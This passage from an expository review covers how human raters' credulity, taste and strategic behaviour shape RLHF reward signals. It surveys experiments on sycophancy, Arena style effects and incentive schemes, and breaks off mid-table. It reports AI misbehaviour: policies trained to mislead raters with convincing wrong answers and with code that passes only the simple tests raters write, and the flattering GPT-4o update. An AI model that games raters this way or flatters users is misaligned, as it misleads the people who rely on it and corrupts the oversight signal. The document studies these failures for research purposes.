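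They followed this with an experiment on 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to a user who held the misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and was the one a reward model rated most convincing out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

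The crowdworkers were not the users who held the belief, so the agreeing answer did not flatter them directly. The pattern also matches the prediction that credulous raters depend less on polish when they know more about the subject. But Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability an AI model assigned to the misconception being true, and the misconceptions a model rates as likely may be the ones that many people believe. A crowdworker who already believed that sugar makes children hyperactive would pick the agreeing answer however it was written. Asking the crowdworkers what they believed before they read the answers would have distinguished those persuaded by the writing from those who already held the misconception.

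The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human comparisons, had a similar weakness. It scored the answer that agreed with a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation did much better, but still scored lower than the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dispute the broad claim that raters reward flattery, pointing out that an AI model should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI grader to score how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was the more agreeable one,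 minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable.

| Dataset and who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data: crowdworkers imagining they had asked | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: members of the public who really had asked | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

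Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, so the overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was for agreement with users who were right. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where people chose answers that endorsed their own invalid moral or interpersonal claims. They may have done so because they still believed they were right, or because they enjoyed the agreement. Neither explanation needs any assumption about the writer. If raters' preference for agreement came from a fixed level of credulity, it would be hard to explain why it almost disappears in Community Alignment, although the three datasets also differ in their raters and answers. The evidence on agreement therefore supports the credulous rater less well than the evidence on tone does.

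### Answers trained to win approval

Level-k models are most relevant once training has shaped answers to please raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a policy's answers before and after such training. In a reading task, 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text) and an AI model's argument for one of two answers to a question. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

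| Task and training signal | Rater error, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policy's answers became barely more accurate during training, but raters approved of them more often. Taste cannot easily explain this, because raters were asked whether the answer was correct and earned more for getting it right. They did not put in less effort either. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the first row of the table, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time when judging the trained policy's answers. Random error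 alone cannot explain an error rate above 50%, so the arguments must have misled them.

The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available. After this training, the policy's incorrect programs could pass every test that a rater wrote, while the untrained policy's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. A rater who knew about this reward would have had good reason to try stranger inputs. These raters did not know which version of the policy they were judging, so they reasonably assumed that a passed test was a sign of quality, but training had made that assumption false.

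In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the setup produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy received passages cut so short that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer language model, among other changes, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

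This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training makes a policy misleading, at least in the reading task. It matters less for the experiment's findings about raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part, and nothing they found suggests that Wen and colleagues measured people's errors incorrectly. The original raters did accept more wrong answers once a policy had learned to sound right. How often companies' policies learn to sound right rather than be right is a separate question, and presumably depends on whether the reward model has enough information to distinguish the two.

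### Whether experience makes people sceptical

If raters start out credulous, they might become less so with practice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. An earlier group had got only 47% of them right. In most of the experiments, participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, before giving a final answer. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

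When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Trust was high in the early conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This pattern is consistent with people starting out credulous, and it agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that people who got no feedback kept misreading a silent sender.

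Participants who learned from the assistant's track record may have learned very little about the assistant itself. A good track record increased trust in a bare hint, such as "the correct answer is A", about as much as in a conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people learned how reliable a cue was without working out what the adviser was trying to do.

In the fourth experiment, participants also followed AI advisers more often (83% of the time) than human ones (65%). Measuring a person's credulity in a game against another student may therefore underestimate their credulity towards a chatbot. But when someone chooses between two answers instead of deciding whether to follow one adviser, equal trust in both answers would cancel out.

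### Beliefs about what a system can do

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed what people believed about a system's competence while keeping the behaviour they judged the same. None of the experiments above did this, so theirs is the closest to a direct test of whether raters reason about the system they judge. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a skilled driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's preference should depend on how well they expect the car to drive.

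The usual model for such clips adds up the rewards in each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula. Dandekar and colleagues replace the rewards with a quantity called the advantage. In their belief-based model, the advantage $A^{\text{belief}}(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$ than to let the policy that the rater imagines choose, if that policy controls everything afterwards. For two clips, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

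$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma_1}\gamma^t A^{\text{belief}} - \sum_{\sigma_2}\gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}\right]\right)}$$

where $\alpha$ (alpha) is the rationality parameter under another name, $t$ counts the steps in a clip, and $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count.

A rater who misjudges a system's ability can teach it to choose the wrong action. For example, a safe action might earn 0 points, while a risky action leads to a second choice that earns 10 points if the system gets it right and loses 10 if it gets it wrong. A rater who expects the system to be right 80% of the time values the risky action at 6 points and prefers it. If the system will really be right only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2 points, so the rater has taught the system to do something harmful. A rater who is too pessimistic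 can teach a capable system to avoid risks worth taking.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$ (delta), then

$$\text{value of the trained policy} \;\ge\; \text{value of the best achievable policy} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-point misjudgement can lead to a loss of at most 10 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and choose without noise, and that training satisfies every preference. It compares the rater's belief with an ideal belief, which is one that leads to the best policy that training could achieve from the available clips. The ideal belief need not be that the system is perfect.

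The extension to several misjudgements uses the largest one as $\delta$, which seems too optimistic. Suppose that only the next step matters ($\gamma = 0$) and that two actions are worth 1 and 0, but the rater values them at 0.4 and 0.6. Each misjudgement is 0.6, but choosing the wrong action loses a full point. Doubling the limit would cover such cases.

Simulations showed the same dependence on accurate beliefs. An agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, making some of its moves at random. The simulated raters sometimes assumed the wrong rate of random moves. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better.

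| Rate the rater assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.9** | **3.1** | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | **−3.7** | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | **−7.4** |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. Underrating a flawless agent worsened the result much more than assuming a clumsy one was flawless, though this may be specific to the grid.

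The human experiment used videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair showed the same route, driven faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The control group was told that their choices would help improve the car, to encourage them to think about what the car would learn.

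People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the person who saw the safe video. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The result is also somewhat fragile. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group. The analysis included only choices that people made with extreme confidence, and the videos could have affected which choices met that standard. Watching a crash might also make people cautious about driving in general, whatever they believe about this car. Another group that watched a crash involving a different car would have tested that.

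If the effect is real, raters' choices depend on something the Bradley-Terry model leaves out. But a belief about skill is different from a belief about honesty or incentives. Someone can think a chatbot is often wrong and still assume it sounds confident only when it has good reason to. Participants in the experiment were also asked to think about what the car would do after training, whereas a sceptical rater thinks about how training has already shaped the answer.

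### Length and formatting in public votes

Large collections of votes on deployed systems are more realistic than any of these experiments, but harder to interpret. The best known come from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

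In 2024 the organisers wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their answer, which was to estimate the effect of style together with the quality of the models. For length, the adjusted formula looks like this:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B) + c\,(L_A - L_B)$$

Here $r$ is a model's score, $L$ is the length of its answer on a standard scale, and $c$ is the effect of length on votes. Similar terms cover headings, lists and other formatting. The adjustment changed the ranking, and the blogger Sean Goedecke notes that Anthropic's models moved up. Arena reports that length was the dominant factor and formatting had much smaller effects. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces a later version that also adjusts for the number of emojis and how positive the answer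 sounds. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes adjustments for length, formatting and loading time.

Raters' style preferences can carry over into reward models trained on their votes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that human evaluators and widely used reward models both favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that adding less than 1% of biased data was enough to bias a reward model significantly.

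The coefficient $c$ is the sum of $b$, the extra quality that a voter infers from each unit of length, and $t$, how much the voter enjoys each unit. Only the sum, $c = b + t$, can be estimated from votes, so $c$ alone does not show how far style fools voters. Suppose one voter thinks that each unit of length indicates half a point more quality but does not enjoy length, while another thinks length is unrelated to quality but enjoys each unit as much as half a point of quality. When two models are equally good and one answer is a unit longer, both voters choose the longer answer 62% of the time. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of that 62% more precise but would not distinguish the two voters.

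A value of $b$ above zero is not necessarily a mistake. Longer answers may be more complete, and then the adjustment removes credit they deserve. Arena acknowledges this problem with its adjustment for positive tone, since tone could be related to quality in ways that the data do not show. An independent measure of answer quality would show how much voters should infer from length, but it would still take one of the tests for taste suggested earlier to tell whether voters infer quality from length or just enjoy longer answers.

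### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse.

The update used a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this signal weakened others that had helped to prevent such behaviour. Some testers said that the model seemed slightly "off", but they had instructions to focus on tone and style. Trials of the new version with some users went well, and OpenAI released it.

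This is the clearest case of users' approval pushing a deployed model in a bad direction, but it is weaker evidence about raters. Chandna and colleagues stress that feedback from users differs from the judgements of paid annotators, and the agreement data from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment also suggest this. A thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, so it can reward flattery that would cancel out in a comparison between two equally flattering answers.

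The case also does not show what the users were thinking. Some may have mistakenly believed the praise, while others may have recognized it as flattery and enjoyed it anyway. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That fits either explanation, since people can tire of flattery whether or not they once believed it.

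### How to measure raters' levels

No study described here measures raters' levels. Most changed the answers, and people can respond to a confident tone or a convincing argument for reasons unrelated to the writer. Dandekar and colleagues kept the clips fixed and changed what people believed about the car's skill. An experiment on levels could similarly keep the answers fixed and change what raters believe about why an answer looks the way it does.

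Researchers would start with pairs of answers whose quality they know, such as thoroughly tested programs. All participants would see the same pairs but get different information about the systems' incentives, as in the test suggested earlier. They would be told that each system learned either to be correct or to be chosen by people who took answers at face value. These descriptions need not be false, because if the answers are short, the researchers can pick ones that both systems gave.

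In the earlier example, answer X has quality 6 and polish 6, and answer Y has quality 4 and polish 7. The table gives the chance that raters choose Y when the rationality parameter is 1, assuming they can judge quality only through polish.

| What raters learn | Takes off three points for training to please | Takes off one point | Ignores the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system learned to please | 73% | 73% | 73% |
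| Only Y's system learned to please | 12% | 50% | 73% |
| Only X's system learned to please | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| Both systems learned to please | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Only the second and third rows distinguish between the raters. A group that receives no information would show what raters assume by default. If that group chose Y 73% of the time, and the rate fell to 12% once people learned how Y's system was trained, they would have been credulous only because they lacked the information. Raters who ignore the information might prefer polished answers, so the researchers should also ask them which answer is more accurate.

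To test whether people can reason a step further, the experiment would need a more heavily polished answer and a third description, in which the system learned to be chosen by people who already discounted polish. Suppose Y's polish is raised to 10. A rater who ignores the description chooses Y 98% of the time. A rater who takes off the usual three points chooses it 73% of the time. A rater who realises that this system must have exaggerated twice as much takes off six points and chooses it 12% of the time.

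People might also mark an answer down because they sense that the researchers disapprove of it. To check for this, some pairs should include a plainly correct answer from the system that learned to please. A rater reasoning about polish would still choose that answer, while one following a hint might not. Each person would have to judge many pairs, partly because levels can change from one task to another. The researchers could then estimate a person's level from half of the choices and test whether it predicts the other half better than a cursed or purely noisy model does.

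## Raters who think about the learner or about other raters

A rater who knows that their choices will train an AI system may pick an answer to teach the system something, even if the other answer is slightly better. A rater whose pay depends on agreeing with colleagues may pick the answer those colleagues are likely to pick. In both cases the choice no longer directly shows which answer the rater thinks is better, but standard training assumes it does.

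### Literal and pedagogic humans

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a person who shows a robot what to do. The robot does not know the reward, meaning the goal it should pursue, and infers it from the person's behaviour. There are four roles:

- A literal human does what the reward favours, with some mistakes.
- A literal learner infers the reward on the assumption that the human is literal.
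- A pedagogic human acts in a way that teaches the literal learner.
- A pedagogic learner infers the reward on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

This is a level-k chain that starts from the literal human. The human and the learner have the same goal, unlike a rater and a policy that exaggerates. A standard reward model is a literal learner, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters choose by quality and ignore what their choices will teach the model.

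In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human walks on grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always walks on grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both humans stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees the human on the pavement. A literal learner puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third, since a literal human might have taken the pavement anyway. A pedagogic learner puts it at zero. If the human was in fact literal, that certainty is a mistake. Averaging the squared error of the robot's belief over both possible rules gives this ranking:

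| Learner | Human | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any game where the human and the learner share a payoff $U$. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pedagogic learner. The proof compares each row of the table with the row below it:

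1. The pedagogic learner is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with the literal learner cannot help: $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human when teaching the literal learner, so replacing the pedagogic human cannot help: $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$.
3. The literal learner is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with the pedagogic learner cannot help: $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$.

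The human does not have to teach perfectly, since the second step only requires teaching to be no worse than literal behaviour. The same proof works for any two neighbouring levels, so a learner that assumes one level too many never does better than one that assumes one level too few.

This ranks outcomes, which is slightly different from ranking how much error a wrong assumption adds. The literal learner in the second row does well partly because it has a better teacher, and a company does not get better teachers by choosing a simpler learner. The company needs to know how much each learner loses with the people it has. In the grass example, assuming too much sophistication adds 0.08 to the error and assuming too little adds 0.06, so the literal learner is the safer choice unless more than 60% of people are pedagogic. In other games, assuming too little can add more error than assuming too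 much. The proof is a reason to be wary of assuming sophistication, but it does not establish which assumption is safer for every task.

### A test with human teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other, the teaching group, was told that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would also count towards their bonus. People in the teaching group often walked over several safe colours, and some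 walked in loops to make the lesson clearer.

The researchers then had a literal and a pedagogic learner guess the reward from these paths. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. The pedagogic learner did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers did not follow that model.

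Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of that group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the first group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pedagogic learner's accuracy dropped by about ten points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

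They also tried a model in which each person makes a pedagogic move with probability $\alpha$ and a literal move otherwise. The best single $\alpha$ for the whole group was 0.5, and the pedagogic learner was 97% accurate with people simulated using that value. When each person had a separate $\alpha$, its accuracy was again 90%. People varied so much that a learner with an accurate model of the average person was still wrong about many individuals.

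Such mixtures explain only part of the result, because a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal learner is more robust to these departures.

A reward model built on the assumption that every rater is sceptical would run a similar risk. When a credulous rater picked a polished answer, the model would treat the choice as strong evidence of quality, as if a sceptic had chosen the answer despite its polish.

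### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. They used the mixture model, which predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either pure model.

They prove with a small example that a better model of behaviour can even make inference worse. Put in terms of raters, suppose a learner wants to know whether a person prefers short or long answers, and considers the two equally likely. Nine people, whose preferences the researchers know, respond to a pair of answers:

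| | "Shorter is better" | "No difference" | "Longer is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who prefer short answers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people who prefer long answers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 predicts that people who prefer long answers will say "no difference" a third of the time, which matches the data exactly, while Model 2 predicts two thirds. Their predictions for everyone else are the same. Model 1 predicts the recorded responses better, making them four times as probable as Model 2 does.

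For inferring preferences, only the three "no difference" responses matter, since the others give the person away under either model. Model 1 treats these three people as equally likely to prefer short or long answers, so it gives their true preferences a combined probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model 2 gives a one-third chance of short and a two-thirds chance of long, and so a combined probability of $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 0.148$. The worse predictor makes the better inference. (The published proof has an extra factor of two thirds in the last figure, apparently a misprint.)

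The example relies on a second error. The learner's prior gives both preferences equal weight, although twice as many people prefer long answers, and Model 2's mistake compensates for this. If the prior had the right proportions, Model 1 would do better than Model 2, 0.148 to 0.128. Correcting only one of two errors can therefore make the result worse if the errors were offsetting each other.

If a level-k model of a company's raters predicted new choices better than the Bradley-Terry model, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that the resulting scores were closer to the true quality of the answers. The company would also need to check the scores on answers whose quality it knows. Hong and colleagues' bound does not replace this check, because it only limits how large the error can be, and the actual error can rise while staying under that limit.

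### From demonstrations to comparisons

Milli and Dragan's evidence comes from demonstrations, in which people could choose any path, and from people who thought they were teaching another person. A rater can only choose between two answers that somebody else selected, which leaves much less room for teaching.

The recursion has no effect if the learner only has to learn which of two answers is better. Suppose a literal rater picks the better answer 73% of the time. A literal learner that sees the choice is then 73% sure that the chosen answer is better. In Milli and Dragan's basic version, a pedagogic human chooses each option in proportion to how strongly it would convince the literal learner of the truth, so a pedagogic rater would also pick the better answer 73% of the time. Teaching can make a difference only if the learner can also infer something else from the choice, such as how much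 length matters in general.

There is good evidence that people behave differently when they know they are training an AI system. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums were between $1 and $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their choices no longer trained anything.

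This might be an improvement for a company, since it presumably wants to know how people think an AI should behave. But it means the same person can give different data depending on what they believe the data are for.

Feedback can also depend on how well the learner has been doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. They heard beforehand that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and saw examples. The dog later took the same step in every condition, and people tended to respond positively if it had been bad and negatively otherwise.

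A rater who grades an answer against expectations in this way would mislead a system trained on thumbs-up ratings. Having raters compare two answers offers some protection. If both answers come from the same policy, the rater expects the same of each, so the expectation cancels out.

Some later work does have people teach through comparisons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats people as active teachers and lets them explain their choices by saying which features they prefer and describing them in words. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the teacher constructs the pairs. When a learner chooses the question, the answer can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities (one bit of information). A teacher who knows the goal can choose a pair that rules out more. In simulations, a teacher who always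 knew what the learner had learned needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions.

That advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught. Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, alternating with a hidden computer teacher. In some rounds the robot first showed the person a pair of arrangements, chosen to correct the person's likely mistakes about what the robot knew. The robot ended up closer to the true goal with these corrections than without them, and closer than when it summarised its own beliefs. The effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). The improvement made in people's own rounds alone was not significantly greater with the corrections than with the summaries.

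Raters at a company know less about the learner than these teachers do. Many people contribute to one reward model, and a rater normally can't know what it has already learned from the others. A rater who tried to teach would therefore rely on a badly outdated picture of the learner. None of these experiments compares a literal learner with a pedagogic one on people's choices between AI answers, so it is still unknown whether Milli and Dragan's result holds for reward models.

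### Misreporting to change the ranking

The teachers above want the learner to learn the right goal, but other raters may want their own favourite answer to win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate, a voting rule under which raters can gain by lying about their preferences.

In the earlier example, the credulous 60% of raters honestly rank the three answers Y, X, W, and the sceptical 40% rank them X, W, Y.

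| What raters report | X | Y | W | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 70% | 60% | 20% | X |
| Credulous raters claim that W beats X | 40% | 60% | 50% | Y |
| Sceptical raters also claim that W beats X | 20% | 60% | 70% | W |

In the second row, the credulous raters push Y into first place by marking down its main rival. This would work even if only slightly more than a third of them did it. In the third row, the sceptical raters anticipate this and back W to stop Y from winning. W then comes first, although every rater thinks X is better than W. If honest reporting is level 0, the credulous raters reason at level 1 and the sceptical ones at level 2, and the extra reasoning makes everybody's data worse.

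Most paid raters probably don't care enough to rate strategically, and each supplies only a small part of the data. Someone with a political or commercial interest in the policy's answers might care enough. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can ruin the result, at least in the worst case and for one method of combining raters with different preferences. In its example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. The method gives this apparently strong preference so much weight that the resulting policy is almost worthless to the group.

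Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any method that prevents raters from gaining by lying can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average value. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

They propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. Once a rater's report is above the median, exaggerating it further has no effect. Under some extra assumptions, raters then have little to gain by lying, and the policy approaches the best one as raters and data increase. However, the median does not correct honest mistakes, since the median rater will be credulous if most raters are.

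### Paying raters to agree

Companies often cannot tell which answer is right, so they may be tempted to pay raters for agreeing with one another. This makes rating something like the guessing game, because each rater's best choice depends on what the other raters will choose.

Suppose 60% of raters are credulous and 40% can see the quality of the answers. If everyone reports honestly, 49% of choices go to Y, which is more polished than X but worse. Now suppose the company pays a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, and the informed raters believe that all their colleagues are credulous. They expect a colleague to pick Y 73% of the time, so they pick Y themselves. The share of choices going to Y rises to 84%, and the reward model scores Y about 1.6 points above X. Two raters now agree 73% of the time, up from 50%, so the company might well conclude that its data had improved.

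The informed raters' mistake is a typical level-1 error. If they had known that 40% of the other raters were informed and honest, they would have expected a narrow majority for X and earned slightly more by telling the truth.

Researchers have designed payments that avoid some of this. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, start from the observation that someone who prefers answer A to answer B should expect a third answer, C, to do well against B and badly against A. They pay each rater according to two colleagues' choices:

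- The rater who compared A with B earns a bonus for choosing A if one colleague preferred C to B, and pays a penalty if that colleague preferred B.
- The same rater earns a bonus for choosing A if another colleague preferred A to C, and pays a penalty if that colleague preferred C.

Honest reporting is then an equilibrium if preferences are consistent enough across the three answers, as they are under the Bradley-Terry model. Honesty still paid better than misreporting on real data about sushi and music preferences, which did not fully meet this condition.

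Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, have raters rank several answers and pay them for each pair they order the same way as another, randomly chosen rater. They acknowledge that paying for agreement can lead people to hide a minority opinion. But under their conditions, a rater who prefers A to B should always think it more likely than not that the other rater does too. Honest ranking then gives the best chance of reaching any given level of pay, so it is the best choice even for raters who dislike risk.

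These conditions can fail when a wrong answer is polished. The theory assumes that, before anyone judges the answers, a rater has no information about which one colleagues will prefer. A rater who sees that Y is wrong but looks impressive does have such information, and may expect to be in the minority.

Raters can also coordinate on visible style. Two raters who each independently judge quality correctly 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, while two who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair where the lengths differ. The 2026 proof that honesty is the best equilibrium rules out this strategy by assuming that raters cannot coordinate on external labels for the answers, but length can serve as such a label.

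### Paying for careful work

A company could instead check and pay each rater separately. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The company wants to estimate $\eta$ and reward annotators for raising it.

Comparing an annotator's choices with an expert's is an inefficient way to tell good annotators from bad ones when the answers are close. If careful annotators and experts each favour the same answer 72% of the time, an annotator who is careful on every pair will agree with the expert about 60% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs about 58%. In three of the four public datasets Liu and colleagues examined, distinguishing the two kinds of annotator reasonably well would take between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions, and an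 annotator might produce only 1,000 labels a week.

They recommend showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match, which makes differences in care much easier to detect. If careful annotators contradict themselves on 1% of repeated pairs, someone who is always careful is consistent on 99% of them, and someone who is careful on 80% of pairs is consistent on 89%.

Liu and colleagues compare two ways of basing pay on the checks, a fixed bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises in proportion to the score. Both fall short of the ideal in which the company can observe care directly, because annotators dislike the risk of losing money through bad luck. When there are already many checks, quadrupling their number cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the fixed bonus. These results come from theory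 and calculations on existing datasets, and the researchers did not test how annotators respond to the payments.

The larger limitation is that the model assumes bad work is always random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would earn full pay without reading anything. A hardworking but credulous rater would also look careful, because the same polish would sway them on the second viewing. Expert checks need more labels to measure carelessness, but they can reveal a shared preference for polished mistakes if the experts do not share it.

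## Tests of ways to correct the errors

A company that suspects its raters are credulous can fit a better model of how they choose, give less weight to suspect choices, train a reward model that reports disagreement, or change how raters do the work. It can also try these remedies on simulated raters first. Researchers have tested something close to each of these ideas, but mostly on simulated people, and none of the tests involved levels of reasoning.

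### A mixture of levels

The most direct remedy is to replace the Bradley-Terry model with one in which raters reason at different levels. Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to comparison data, so this is a proposal. Each rater has a level that the company cannot observe, and each level has its own rule for choosing. Write $f(k)$ for the share of raters at level k, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, and $P_k(c_j \mid r)$ for the probability that a level-k rater makes the choice $c_j$ on pair $j$ when the answers have qualities $r$. The probability of everything that one rater chose is then

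$$\sum_k f(k) \prod_j P_k(c_j \mid r)$$

To estimate quality, the company needs to know which raters are credulous, and to find the credulous raters it needs to know the quality. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM) gets round this by starting from a guess and repeating two steps:

1. Use the current estimates to calculate the probability that each rater is at each level.
2. Re-estimate the shares and the qualities, counting each rater's choices towards each level in proportion to those probabilities.

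Suppose 100 raters each compare five pairs like X and Y, in which one answer is better by two points and the other is more polished by one point. Sixty raters are credulous and pick the polished answer 73% of the time. The other 40 can see the quality and pick it 12% of the time. A typical set of results would look like this:

| Polished answers picked, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
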